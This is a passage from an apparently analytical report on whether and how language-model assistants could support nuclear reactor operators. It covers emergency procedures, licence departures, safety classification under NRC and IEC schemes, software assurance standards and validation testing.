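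After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered US plants to keep portable pumps and generators for similar accidents. An assistant would compete with instruments, valves and lighting for power from those generators, and it would probably have low priority.

### Conditions outside the data

Severe accidents at power reactors are very rare, so developers would have to rely mostly on simulations to train and test an assistant for them. *A survey on artificial intelligence in nuclear emergency preparedness and response* treats data sources as a key component of any AI model for nuclear emergencies. Simulations can supply a lot of data, but only about the conditions someone chose to simulate.

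In a control-rod experiment, Lee and colleagues increased the number of simulated training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the share of the model's attempts that ended within 1% of the target power rose from 6% to 92%. All of those examples covered normal conditions, and the researchers state that the results do not yet address off-normal operation.

Assistants may also handle unusual readings poorly. Lee and colleagues describe earlier tests in which models estimated physical quantities from video. When researchers replaced the supplied measurements with unusual ones, the models' estimates often drifted back towards typical values. The tests didn't involve nuclear plants, but accident readings are unusual by definition. People can also discount unusual readings. At Three Mile Island, technicians measured some core temperatures above 2,000°F by hand, and their supervisor dismissed the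 readings as unreliable.

Showing operators the exact approved text works poorly for severe accident guidelines, because the right choice can depend on things nobody may know, such as how much hydrogen has collected or whether the reactor vessel has failed. An assistant could reasonably list the documented options and the harm each might do. If it ranked them, it would be making the judgement that the guidelines leave to people.

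### The safety parameter display system

The closest precedent for an advisory aid is the safety parameter display system. In December 1982, after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC told every operating plant to install one. The NRC later wrote in a guide for reviewers that the accident had shown the need to improve how information reaches reactor operators. The system was a screen near the operators that continuously showed a small set of important readings, which had to cover control of the nuclear reaction, core cooling, the integrity of the coolant system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building.

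The NRC did not require the display to meet full safety-grade standards, such as surviving an earthquake or working after any single failure, because the ordinary panels, which had to meet those standards, already gave operators the information they needed. It did require the display to be electrically isolated so that a fault in it could not disturb the safety systems. Licensees also had to write procedures for judging the plant's condition with and without the display, and train crews to do both.

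Only part of this reasoning applies to an assistant. A read-only assistant that repeats what the panels show would be an addition in the same sense. But the display showed readings, and each had a counterpart elsewhere in the control room. If the screen gave a level of 34% and the panel gave 24%, an operator could see the conflict. An instruction such as "leave the pump off" has no matching instrument, so the operator has to find the procedure and work out the answer again to discover that it is wrong.

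The exemption also depends on crews using the panels. If operators come to rely on the assistant first and check the instruments only when something seems odd, the instruments are no longer much of a backup, even though they still work.

Even with this simple aid, engineers at one plant added so many values for diagnosing and controlling events that the information spread over many screens. They had to cut it back so that supervisors could judge the plant's condition quickly. Designers of an assistant will also be tempted to include too much, since a program that answers any question has no natural limit on its scope.

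### Departing from the licence

In an emergency, the safest action sometimes breaks the plant's own rules. Section 50.54(x) of the federal regulations lets a licensee depart from a licence condition or technical specification if the action is reasonable and "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and if no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the action first. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest rank that may give approval.

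If a reactor urgently needs water and the technical specifications reserve the only working pump for another system, a senior operator could approve using that pump. The rule governs the approval but doesn't restrict who can suggest the idea, so an assistant apparently could.

A crew can justify departing from the plant's limits only if it believes that no permitted action is immediately apparent. An assistant that relies on retrieval would have weak grounds for reporting that "no approved alternative exists", because a failed search looks the same as a missing document. In the Minecraft test, some models denied that an item existed because their manual didn't mention it. A false report from an assistant could lead a senior operator to break a limit unnecessarily.

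An assistant is better suited to searching for permitted alternatives. If it finds one, the crew can open the document and check. If it finds nothing, it should show which documents it searched and leave the conclusion to the senior operator. An assistant designed to display only approved text would never suggest a departure from procedure, and crews would need to know this so that they don't mistake the lack of a suggestion for advice against departing.

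The NRC affirmed Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for advanced reactors, on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Part 53 uses almost the same test, but the eCFR text also allows a generally licensed reactor operator to approve the departure. Under either rule, the approval must come from a person, not an assistant.

### Fifteen minutes to classify

US plants sort emergencies into four classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", each with preset thresholds called emergency action levels. Appendix E to Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets minimum requirements for emergency plans, gives a licensee 15 minutes to assess, classify and declare an emergency. The 15 minutes start when indications that the plant has crossed a threshold become available to the operators, even if nobody has noticed them. The licensee may not use this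 time to try to fix the problem and so avoid declaring an emergency. After declaring an emergency, it has another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities.

Comparing readings with a table under time pressure looks like promising work for software. Conventional code could make the comparison and show which threshold the plant had crossed. A language model could help find the relevant row from a loosely worded question, if it was quick enough. But the model setting that did best in Idaho's test on containment pressures took about eight minutes for a search, more than half the time allowed.

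Classifying an emergency too low delays protection for the public, classifying it too high can start an unnecessary evacuation, and either error can hurt people. Around 50 patients from a hospital and a care home near Fukushima Daiichi died during or soon after their evacuation. The NRC acknowledges in its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that protective actions carry risks of their own. It also explains that a general emergency currently triggers prompt action in a zone about 10 miles in radius. An assistant's mistake about a single threshold could therefore affect a whole district.

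The proposal would let plants of every type choose performance-based emergency planning, which until now has been open mainly to smaller and newer designs, and would generally set the planning zone at 2 to 10 miles. The NRC's discussion of these changes doesn't mention the 15-minute limit or the rule on emergency departures. The performance-based rule requires a plant to classify events according to its emergency plan but doesn't set a time limit, so a large plant that switched might get its limit from its plan instead.

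Classification would stay on the list of "risk-significant" functions, along with notification, assessment and protective actions. Licensees would still have to evaluate whether changes affecting those functions made the plan less effective. Giving an assistant a role in classification would probably require that evaluation. However, the NRC would no longer require people with no direct responsibility for the emergency programme to review all of it, because it considers that review redundant given its own oversight. This would remove one chance for an outsider to notice that staff had come to depend on the assistant.

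These changes were still a proposal in the summer of 2026. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for public comments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC has finalised a different rule, on reusing government test data, and described it as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the presidential order behind the overhaul.

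### Support outside the control room

A control-room crew can act on advice within seconds. Engineers in the technical support centre have more time, and several of them can check an answer against drawings and calculations before anyone acts. But the centre usually takes up to about an hour to staff, so it can't help the crew in the first minutes. Off-site responders, such as fire services and health officials, have different questions, about contamination, shelter and evacuation. They also have less nuclear training to help them spot a mistake.

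The few published tests of language models in radiation emergencies mostly concern this last group. *Exploring the role of large language models in radiation emergency response* (Chandra and Chakraborty, 2024) examined how well models understood varied questions in a radiation emergency setting, but did not test instructions to reactor operators. Ito and colleagues, whose own study is discussed next, cite the paper as suggesting that chatbots could support human decisions.

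*Producing nuclear disaster prevention materials with artificial intelligence chatbots* (Ito, Furukawa and colleagues, 2025) examines information for the public. The researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5, Copilot and Gemini 34 search terms that people in Fukushima Prefecture had used in the week of the accident. The chatbots produced 816 texts in Japanese, of which 48 (5.9%) contained obvious errors. Some mixed up facts about Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa, another plant on the same coast. Another confused the separate Fukushima No. 2 plant with Unit 2 at Daiichi. The Idaho assistant made a similar error when it copied another plant's temperature into its draft for Farley.

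The true error rate was probably higher, because the researchers removed texts with obvious mistakes and did not otherwise check accuracy. The remaining texts were often easier to understand than web pages. When asked to write for 12-year-olds, Gemini met the study's standard for clarity 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the pages. None of the scored chatbot texts met the standard for telling readers what to do, possibly because the prompts asked for explanations rather than instructions. The study also used 2024 models, and current ones are much stronger.

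Chemical accidents offer a closer parallel to giving instructions. *ChEmREF* (2025) tested models on responses to spills and leaks, using 1,035 hazardous chemicals and the guidebook that US responders carry. The models often left numerical values out of their recommendations or greatly overestimated them. Overestimating an evacuation distance makes people leave when they could have stayed indoors, even though it might look cautious. Radiation responders need the same kind of figures, which is a reason to have software copy distances and dose limits from approved tables.

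### Whether to use one at all

The argument for using an assistant in an emergency is strongest for tasks that crews are known to struggle with. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind events, and nobody combined the pressure and temperature readings to work out how close the coolant was to boiling. A crew with fewer documents to handle might miss fewer steps and have more attention for the plant. If plants refuse all such help, tired operators will go on making errors that it might have prevented.

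In an emergency, however, crews have the least time to check an assistant's answers, and developers have tested assistants least in these conditions. In step 7, the crew has two minutes to see whether the standby pump works. If the assistant takes 20 seconds to answer and the crew takes 30 to check the answer in the procedure, the step takes 50 seconds instead of the 30 it would take without the assistant. Under that pressure, people are likely to skip the check, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on automation bias.

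Most of the benefits above come from functions that don't need a language model: calculating a margin, keeping the operator's place in a procedure, running a timer, and comparing a reading with a threshold. A model does help with searching unfamiliar documents, but the technical support centre is a better place for it than the control room. A plant could get most of the benefit this way and avoid the worst of the risk. Conversational guidance at the controls would then have to be justified by the remaining improvement, which no experiment has measured.

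### Losing the assistant partway through

Any plant that used an assistant would have to assume that it could fail during an emergency. The crew would then lose its answers, and might also lose the list of completed steps, the timers and the record of which procedure they had interrupted. Marking a paper copy of the procedure as they went would keep their place, but would use up some of the time the assistant saved.

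The assistant's return after a power cut could be harder to handle than its loss, because its record would be missing everything the crew had done in the meantime. It might tell them to start a pump they had deliberately stopped. It should stay out of use until the crew has confirmed the current step and the state of the equipment, and in a fast-moving accident they may be right to keep it out of use.

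The old requirement to train with and without the safety display is a precedent for the simulator sessions suggested earlier, in which the assistant fails halfway through. Instructors could measure how long the crew takes to find the correct step on paper, especially during a transfer between procedures. If finding it takes longer than the step allows, as it might with the two-minute limit in step 7, the paper procedure needs to be open and up to date from the start.

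## How regulators decide how much assurance such software needs

The more a plant's safety depends on a piece of software, the more evidence regulators want that it works. Engineers call ranking software in this way safety classification. No regulator appears to have published a class for language-model assistants, so this section draws on regulations, technical standards and the treatment of older control-room software.

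### From a function to a class

Classification usually takes four steps:

1. Name the function, such as "tell the crew whether the steam generator has enough water".
2. Ask what happens if the function fails when the plant needs it, or misleads the people using it.
3. Rank the function by its importance and give the equipment that performs it a matching class.
4. Build, test and maintain the equipment to the standards for that class.

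Step 7 of the invented procedure shows why the answer to the second question depends on the plant. If a backup pump starts automatically when the level gets very low, a wrong answer from the assistant reduces the safety margin before the automatic system limits the harm. But if an operator has to start the only available pump by hand, the same wrong answer could lead to fuel damage.

Even the first step is difficult for a conversational assistant because, unlike a level gauge, which has one function, an assistant that accepts any question has no fixed list of functions. An operator might ask it for a training date and then how to restore cooling. Engineers normally class a system with several functions by the most important one. A licensee that wanted a low class would therefore have to use software to restrict what the assistant can answer, since a written policy wouldn't stop a tired operator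 from asking.

### The US division

US regulators mainly distinguish between safety-related equipment and everything else. Under section 50.2 of the federal regulations, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it, during and after the events the plant's designers had to allow for, to keep the reactor's coolant system intact, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit accidents that could expose the public to high doses of radiation. Safety-related equipment must meet the quality assurance rules in Appendix B to Part 50, which cover design, purchasing, testing and records.

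Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also list equipment "important to safety", a looser term that includes some equipment outside the safety-related group. They found that the US rules didn't explicitly address AI. They concluded that AI must still meet the requirements for plant instrumentation and control, because it has to run on a digital system, and that its use and class would determine which requirements apply. At the time, plants used AI only for non-safety work.

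Plants can refine the ranking with risk calculations. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, describes an approach the NRC has been exploring for software that monitors the condition of equipment. It sets the level of scrutiny by four factors:

- how much the equipment matters to plant risk
- whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts
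- what a failure could cause, such as an incorrect action
- whether the technology is proven or novel

This approach is for maintenance, so it doesn't settle how to treat advice to a crew. But it counts the harm from an incorrect action as well as from a malfunction, and an assessment of an assistant would need to do the same.

A simple calculation shows why risk figures can't yet settle the question for an assistant:

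added risk = frequency of the event × chance of a wrong answer × chance that the crew misses it

Suppose that an event happens once in 100 years of reactor operation, that the assistant gives a wrong answer one time in 1,000, and that every wrong answer the crew misses leads to core damage. If the crew misses 5% of wrong answers, the assistant adds a core damage risk of 0.5 in a million per year. If the crew misses half of them, the added risk is 5 in a million. NRC guidance on plant changes treats an increase below 1 in a million per year as very small. The same software would therefore be above or below that threshold depending on how many wrong answers the crew catches, and nobody has measured that rate for an assistant in a control room.

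### The international categories

Many other countries use standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Nuclear power plants* (2020), usually known as IEC 61226, sorts functions into categories A, B and C, and leaves those with no direct safety role uncategorised. It then assigns the systems that perform these functions to classes 1, 2 and 3. The method relies mainly on fixed rules about accidents and their consequences, and supplements them with risk calculations.

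The 2020 edition follows guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose criteria include how severe the consequences of a failure would be and how soon after an accident the plant needs the function. In that guidance, a "controlled state" is one in which the plant can maintain its basic safety functions long enough to reach a lasting safe state. The table simplifies these criteria.

| Category | Typical function | Main software standard |
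|---|---|---|
| A | Reaching a controlled state after an accident, where failure would have severe consequences, such as an automatic reactor trip | IEC 60880 |
| B | Reaching and keeping a lasting safe state, or backing up a category A function | IEC 62138 |
| C | Other functions with a smaller safety role, including some accident monitoring and communication | IEC 62138, with lighter requirements |
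| None | Work with no direct safety role, such as searching old reports | Ordinary commercial practice |

The categories don't correspond exactly to the US groups. A category C function can have formal safety requirements in one country while the equivalent US equipment is classed as not safety-related. A supplier's claim that its assistant is "non-safety" therefore means little unless the supplier names the classification scheme.

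### Does advice carry the importance of the action?

An assistant that only advises can't start a pump or open a valve. The most important question in classifying it is probably whether it should still have the same class as the equipment it advises on.

One argument for giving it the same class is that classification starts from the function, not the means of performing it. The scope of IEC 61226 includes systems that inform operating staff and systems that enable manual actions to prevent or limit accidents. Some accidents require a planned manual action because no automatic system will perform it. US NRC guidance puts the gauges that operators need for such an action in its most demanding category of accident instruments, with requirements such as earthquake resistance and reliable power. These gauges don't act on the plant either, but operators depend on them to take the correct action.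 If the gauge showing 24% needs this level of assurance, it would be odd to require much less of software that reads it and tells the operator what to do.

The opposing argument is that the assistant's advice affects the plant only if the operator acts on it. A licensed operator has the approved procedure, the panel instruments and the training to act without the assistant. Regulators also don't assign a safety class to an engineer who telephones the control room with a suggestion. The NRC accepted similar reasoning when it exempted the safety parameter display from full safety-grade standards. Requiring the highest class for every aid could also keep modest tools that would reduce human error out of the control room.

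The NRC treats the gauge and the display consistently, because crews need the gauge for the planned action but could do without the display. By the same test, an assistant could be in a lower class if the plant's safety analysis didn't assume its use and the crew could complete every required action in time without it.

That test works for an assistant that stops answering, but less well for one that misleads, because a crew given a wrong limit may stop looking for the right one. Engineers already consider a similar fault in automatic equipment, called spurious actuation, in which a system acts when it shouldn't, for example by opening a valve during normal operation. They could treat a wrong instruction from an assistant the same way, since an operator may carry it out.

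Putting the assistant in a lower class would then require evidence that the crew can manage without it and that they will usually notice when it is wrong. Plants already have much of the evidence for the first point from years of training crews without an assistant. The experiments on doctors and pilots give good reason not to assume the second.

### How regulators have treated computerised procedures

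Computerised procedures are the nearest existing case, because they also put instructions on a screen for a crew to follow. The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Human Factors Issues* (2008) gives its reviewers 30 criteria for them. The criteria cover any procedure shown on a screen, including emergency procedures and severe accident guidelines. Several apply directly to an assistant:

- The system may recommend a procedure, but the operator selects and starts it.
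- It should always show the most recently approved version and should not change the approved text.
- It should tell the operator when plant data are invalid or the system can't validate them.
- Automated steps should stop at hold points, for example before a caution, a decision, a peer check or an action that could affect compliance with technical specifications.
- The procedure's title should stay on the screen.
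- Operators should have backup copies of emergency procedures with the same content, within easy reach.

The rule against changing approved text affects the four designs described earlier differently. An assistant that displays step 7 word for word could comply, but one that restates the step in its own words could comply only if the approved text remained the instruction and the restatement was clearly separate. The Korean agent that wrote a replacement when it found no relevant passage in its manual would break the rule.

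Under the criterion on recommendations, a language model could find the right procedure from a loosely worded question. For emergency procedures with automation, the criteria also call for the system to monitor entry conditions, cautions and branches, and to handle several procedures in use at once. Conventional software would be better suited to those tasks.

The backup can be paper or a safety-related computerised system. This implies that the main system need not be safety-related, because the crew can turn to something that doesn't depend on it. This arrangement protects well against a blank screen, but it protects against wrong information only if somebody checks the backup while the main system still appears to be working.

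The crew at a plant described by NS Energy does something similar. After a reactor trip, the shift supervisor works through the first emergency procedure alone on a computerised system called Compro. The other operators monitor the plant independently, using the alarms and conventional instruments, and the crew verifies the information from the computerised procedures in a later phase of the response. A plant with an assistant could divide the work the same way if it had enough people on shift.

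The 2008 criteria were interim guidance for reviewing new plant designs, and applicants could propose other methods. According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, the agency has since closed the document and moved its content into chapter 18 of NUREG-0800, the plan its staff use to review applications. Reviewers also have NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines on control-room displays and controls, which cover computerised procedures and automation. In July 2020, the NRC added guidance on degraded digital systems to NUREG-0700, which would help reviewers judge how an assistant behaves when part of it fails.

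In February 2026, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved a new edition of IEEE 1786, *Recommended Practice for Human Factors Applications of Computerized Operating Procedure Systems* (2026). The 2011 and 2022 editions were guides, which in IEEE's terms offer possible approaches, while a recommended practice states the preferred ones. The new edition covers how a system looks, works and fits into the crew's tasks but, with limited exceptions, not the technical content of the procedures. That exclusion makes sense when the words on the screen come from an approved file, but an assistant that writes its own instructions also produces technical content.

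There is also less US precedent than the number of documents suggests. Ulrich and colleagues note that computerised procedures have barely entered the main control rooms of US commercial plants. Reviewers have detailed criteria but relatively little experience of how crews use such systems over many years.

### The 2024 paper by three regulators

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published a joint approach to AI risk that sorts uses by the consequences of failure and by how much the AI does without people.

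| | People decide with the AI's help | The AI decides with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3: people can check the output before acting | Region 4: people may not have time to check it |

The document has no legal force. The regulators state that readers should not treat it as "either requirements or guidance", and that the chart does not specify how to measure the risk. A licensee can't show that its assistant is acceptable by placing it in one of the chart's four regions.

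The chart is still useful, particularly for its distinction between regions 3 and 4, which the regulators base mainly on whether people can check the output within a reasonable time. An assistant that advises a crew seems to belong on the left-hand side because people make the decision, but its region also depends on whether they have time to check its answers. An operator preparing a pump test can compare the answer with the procedure, but may not be able to with two minutes left on step 7 and alarms sounding. The same assistant could therefore move from region 3 to region 4 during a shift without any change to its software.

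Uses that seem low-consequence can also have larger consequences. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which makes the reactor trip more often and puts extra demand on its safety systems. A document assistant could have a similar effect if engineers used its answers to lengthen maintenance intervals at many plants.

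The three regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse and understand more of the ways it might fail. In step 7, one line of conventional code can compare 24% with 30%, so the comparison doesn't need a language model.

The regulators' most relevant example is a licensee that wants to put AI in the control room to help reactor operators make decisions. The regulators found no specific standards for this. They would expect the licensee to choose the closest existing standards and guidance, such as those on control rooms, software and classification, and identify where these don't fit. The licensee would then have to cover the gaps in other ways, possibly with conventional systems that existing standards fully address.

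An annex lists typical documents for the job, but a licensee would need to look beyond it. It omits IEEE 1786 and IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2016), the international standard on computerised procedures in control rooms. It also gives the 2002 revision of NUREG-0700 instead of the 2020 one.

In October 2025, IEC narrowed part of the gap by publishing its first standard on operator support systems, which are tools that help staff assess a situation and decide what to do. *Nuclear facilities* (IEC 63435, 2025) covers control-room staff, maintenance engineers and emergency teams. It has clauses on safety classification, accuracy, response time and loss of the system, and lists computerised procedures among its examples. It is mainly for new facilities, although IEC says designers can also use it for existing ones.

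The standard deliberately focuses on principles rather than particular technologies, and its requirements also apply to types of support system it doesn't name, probably including conversational assistants. But it isn't specific to AI, and other documents cover system development, so a licensee would still have to decide how to apply software standards to a language model.

### What the software standards require

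Four standards cover most of this subject. IEC 60880 applies to category A software, and IEC 62138 applies to categories B and C. In the US, IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds requirements for computers to the general standard for reactor safety systems. IEEE 1012 covers verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job for its real users in realistic conditions. The four differ in detail and strictness, but they share several requirements for the most important systems.

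Requirements should be traceable, meaning that engineers can follow each one to the design, code and tests that address it, and follow each piece of code back to a requirement. In conventional software, "Always show a caution with the step it applies to" could lead to one routine and a dozen tests. In a language model, nobody can identify the parameters that carry out that requirement. Tracing the model's functions back to requirements is no easier, because a general-purpose model can do many things outside the plant's requirements, such as writing poems.

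The software should behave predictably, responding to the same input in the same way and within a known time. A language model can come close to this if the program always picks the most probable next fragment of text, limits the length of the answer and runs on fixed software and dedicated hardware. But engineers can't infer from a repeatable answer to one question how the model will answer a slightly different one. In the Idaho tests, adding "in psig" to a question turned right answers into wrong ones.

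Code should be reviewable, meaning that another engineer can read it and work out what it will do. The program that runs a language model is conventional code and may be quite short, but the model's answers depend mostly on its numerical settings. The model that took the licensing exam had 31 billion of them.

For the most critical software, IEEE 1012 calls for independent verification by people who didn't build the system, don't report to the developers' managers, and control their own budget. Such a team can test a language model, but it needs a specification to test against. It can check a requirement like "display step 7 exactly" character by character, but it has no complete set of right answers for "give useful advice when no procedure fits".

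Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, tried to make a model easier to review. Lee fine-tuned a small Gemma model on questions about boiling-water reactors, then looked for the neurons (small computing units inside the model) that had changed most in one layer and found six that stood out. Fine-tuning raised the model's average score for matching the wording of reference answers from 0.027 to 0.150, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching off all six neurons lowered it to 0.139.

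The drop was statistically significant, but it was only about 9% of the improvement, so most of the improvement didn't depend on those six neurons. Lee acknowledges that the score measures an answer's wording, not whether it is true. The experiment shows that researchers can find parts of a model that affect its nuclear answers, but this is still very far from tracing one safety requirement through a model, let alone all of them.

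The table applies these requirements to an assistant. Its judgements are inferences from the standards and the evidence so far, not rulings by a regulator.

| Requirement | What can meet it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, identified version | The language model | The licensee can store the model file and check that nobody has changed it |
| Repeatable answers within a time limit | The language model, on dedicated hardware | Engineers can fix the settings and limit the length of answers |
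| Each requirement traced to code and tests | Only the software around the model | The model has no separate part for each requirement |
| Code that a reviewer can follow | Only the software around the model | Reviewers can't read the model's settings as instructions |
| Exact text, units and revision | Only the software around the model | It can copy them from a controlled file |
| Proof that free-form advice is right in unforeseen conditions | Neither | Nobody can write down all the right answers in advance |
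| A justified failure probability for the model | Neither, at present | No accepted method exists for calculating one |

The last row reflects the three regulators' statement that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. They suggest getting that assurance from the wider system, for example by using conventional software to limit the AI's output.

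An assistant that displays exact text could be limited to the list of approved steps. Engineers could then apply a demanding standard to the software that fetches and displays the text, while treating the model as an unreliable source of suggestions.

As well as using a list of approved steps, the conventional software would have to check the procedure's entry conditions against the plant's state, because a step that is safe during shutdown may be dangerous at full power. If the model were the only safeguard against a wrong choice, the plant would still depend on it for safety, however carefully engineers had built the display.

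Calling the assistant a "tool" shouldn't change how a regulator treats it. Similarly, the UK regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors to assess programmable chips designed with hardware description languages as they would software, because the complexity and design process are similar.

A language model used away from the control room can raise similar questions, as in Idaho National Laboratory's work on converting procedures into data. The three regulators would ask whether such a tool can introduce or miss a fault, and whether people can check its output by other means. The conversion tool could introduce or miss a fault, but its reviewers have far more time to check its output than an operator does.

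### Where the four uses would probably fall

The author inferred the placements below from the definitions and precedents above. They assume that the assistant can't send commands to the plant and that the crew keeps its normal instruments and approved procedures. A regulator could reasonably place the assistant differently for a particular plant.

| Use | Likely US group | Likely IEC category | Region in the 2024 paper | What could raise the class |
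|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Not safety-related | None | 1 | Engineers use the answers in safety analysis or maintenance decisions without checking them |
| Finding the right procedure | Not safety-related | None or C | 1 for minor tasks, 3 for procedures that affect safety | The software opens a procedure without the operator choosing it |
| Guiding routine steps | Not safety-related, with extra quality controls | C for tasks on safety equipment | Usually 3 | Crews stop reading the approved text |
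| Advising in an emergency | Not safety-related only if the crew can act safely without it and catch its errors | C as an extra aid, B or A if the plant relies on it | 3 with time to check, 4 without | The safety analysis counts on the advice, or the crew has no time to check it |

The third row may look lenient, since a routine error can disable equipment that the plant needs later. An operator who restores the wrong valve after a test might leave a standby pump unable to deliver water, and nobody would find out until the next test or an accident. Such a routine mistake could affect a category A function, which is a good reason to class the guidance by the equipment involved and perhaps to exclude the assistant from some tasks.

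Emergency advice is the hardest to classify. A licensee could keep the class low by stating in its safety analysis that crews don't rely on the assistant. As with the safety parameter display, however, that would be true only while crews kept consulting their ordinary instruments and procedures first. A low class should therefore come with regular checks on how crews use the assistant, including how often they open the approved text before they act.

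If a plant relied on the assistant for emergency advice, the assistant might have to meet IEC 60880 or, in the US, the requirements for safety-related software. A language model that writes its own instructions could not meet either today.

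## How an assistant can be tested before use

An assistant can stay in a lower safety class only if crews can manage without it and will usually notice when it is wrong. A licensee would need tests, especially to show that crews will usually notice its errors. Nobody appears to have published a test of a language-model assistant that meets the NRC's expectations for control-room systems. The methods below come from a 2026 evaluation framework, NRC review guidance, statistical tests of conventional reactor software, and older papers on how much testing can prove.

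### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Engineers who test conventional software start with a specification and the code. For the check in step 7, "above 30% and not falling", they might test levels of 29%, 30% and 31%, each one rising, steady and falling. Nine tests are enough because they can read the code and see that it treats 60% the same as 31%.

Testers can't check every answer a language model gives against a list of right answers, because many questions have no complete list. They also can't assume that a model that answers one question correctly will answer a similar one correctly, because a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that digital systems in general can respond to similar inputs in unrelated ways, so a correct result for one input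 doesn't guarantee a correct result for its neighbour. Engineers can look for the points where the behaviour of conventional code changes, but nobody knows where those points are in a language model.

There are also far too many possible inputs to try them all. The emergency procedure for losing all alternating-current power, described earlier, had 36 main steps and 96 physically possible combinations of plant conditions. If an operator's question has 12 words, and each word has one common alternative, the operator could phrase it in 4,096 ways. Combining these gives about 14 million cases for a single procedure. At one second each, they would take more than five months to run, even without varying the sensor readings or the earlier conversation.

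### The GAINE framework

Testers therefore have to choose what to test. Idaho National Laboratory has published a framework for this, adapted from an earlier one for evaluating control rooms (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, July 2026). The framework divides a language model's life into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying the system and monitoring it in use. Each phase has three types of evaluation: verification, validation, and benchmarking against earlier versions or other systems.

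Software can carry out part of each evaluation and people do the rest, which gives 24 kinds of check. Boring and colleagues describe the checks only in general terms, so this table gives illustrative examples for a procedure assistant. Each cell lists the automatic check before the human one.

| Phase | Verification | Validation | Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Compare every stored step with the issued revision; have a procedure writer check that cautions stay with their steps | Search for missing procedures; ask operators whether the test questions resemble their own | Compare coverage with the previous index; have experts compare samples |
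| Development | Confirm that the model and settings match the design; have engineers review the requirements | Score answers to questions with known answers; have operators rate the others | Put the same questions to several models; have experts compare pairs of answers |
| Deployment | Try to make the assistant display an unapproved step; have experts review its readiness | Replay recorded simulator sessions; have crews use it in a simulator | Compare response times with the previous release; have crews also work with a computerised procedure |
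| Monitoring | Repeat the acceptance tests; have experts check it against current rules | Log failed searches; have auditors watch how crews use it | Track scores over time; compare crew performance with earlier records |

The framework's main strength is that it shows which checks a supplier has not covered. A supplier that offers only benchmark scores, such as results on the NRC licensing exam, has covered one of the 24.

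It also separates automatic scores from human judgements, which don't always agree. Boring and colleagues found this with MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises documents in the NRC's public library, although they don't give figures. In step 7, for example, a program that scores answers by how many words they share with the approved text would give "above 20% and not falling" a high mark because only one number differs, but an operator would consider the answer useless.

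Boring and colleagues recommend human evaluation when a model's output will be used in safety-critical work, or when a plausible answer might mask the model's lack of knowledge. Both conditions apply to a procedure assistant. Boring and colleagues would allow fewer checks for a small model with a narrow use unrelated to safety.

The framework doesn't specify which measurements to use or what score is good enough. Two licensees could complete all 24 kinds of check, with one accepting an assistant that gets 95% of steps right and the other requiring 99.99%. Boring and colleagues plan to provide guidance on specific measures. They also warn that evaluation can't make up for a poor understanding of the work the model is meant to help with. For an assistant, this means studying how crews use procedures before writing any test questions.

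The most important problem is that operators may not notice a wrong answer while they work. Even a careful evaluation by experts at a desk can miss this, because the experts are looking for mistakes while an operator in the middle of a procedure is trying to run the plant. Only a trial with crews can show whether operators notice the error.

### Integrated system validation

The established way to run such a trial is integrated system validation, which tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together. The NRC describes it in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review how designers account for a plant's operators. The current version is Revision 3, from 2012. The NRC's latest guidelines on control-room displays, published in January 2026, still refer reviewers to it.

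The NRC expects a review of this validation if a change to an existing plant may alter operators' tasks, make them more demanding, or interact with existing displays and procedures in ways that could harm performance. An assistant that guides crews through steps would clearly meet these criteria, though a document search tool for engineers probably would not.

NUREG-0711 sets out detailed criteria for the trial:

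- The people running it must not have helped to design the system, although they may work for the same company.
- The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The licensee shouldn't choose its best crews or reuse people from earlier evaluations.
- The simulator should closely reproduce the whole control room, including delays. If the assistant takes 20 seconds to answer in the plant, it should take 20 seconds in the trial.
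- Crews should practise until their performance is stable, but not on the scenarios in the trial.
- The scenarios should cover normal work, equipment failures and accidents, including some worse than the plant's designers had to allow for. They should also cover heavy workloads and, as far as possible, fatigue.

The NRC's criteria on scenarios are especially relevant to an assistant. The NRC lists the loss of computer-based procedures among the failures to include. It asks for situations designed to cause human errors, so that testers can see whether people recover from them. It also warns against choosing too many scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to go well. A supplier's demonstration of its assistant handling a textbook pipe break would not satisfy these criteria.

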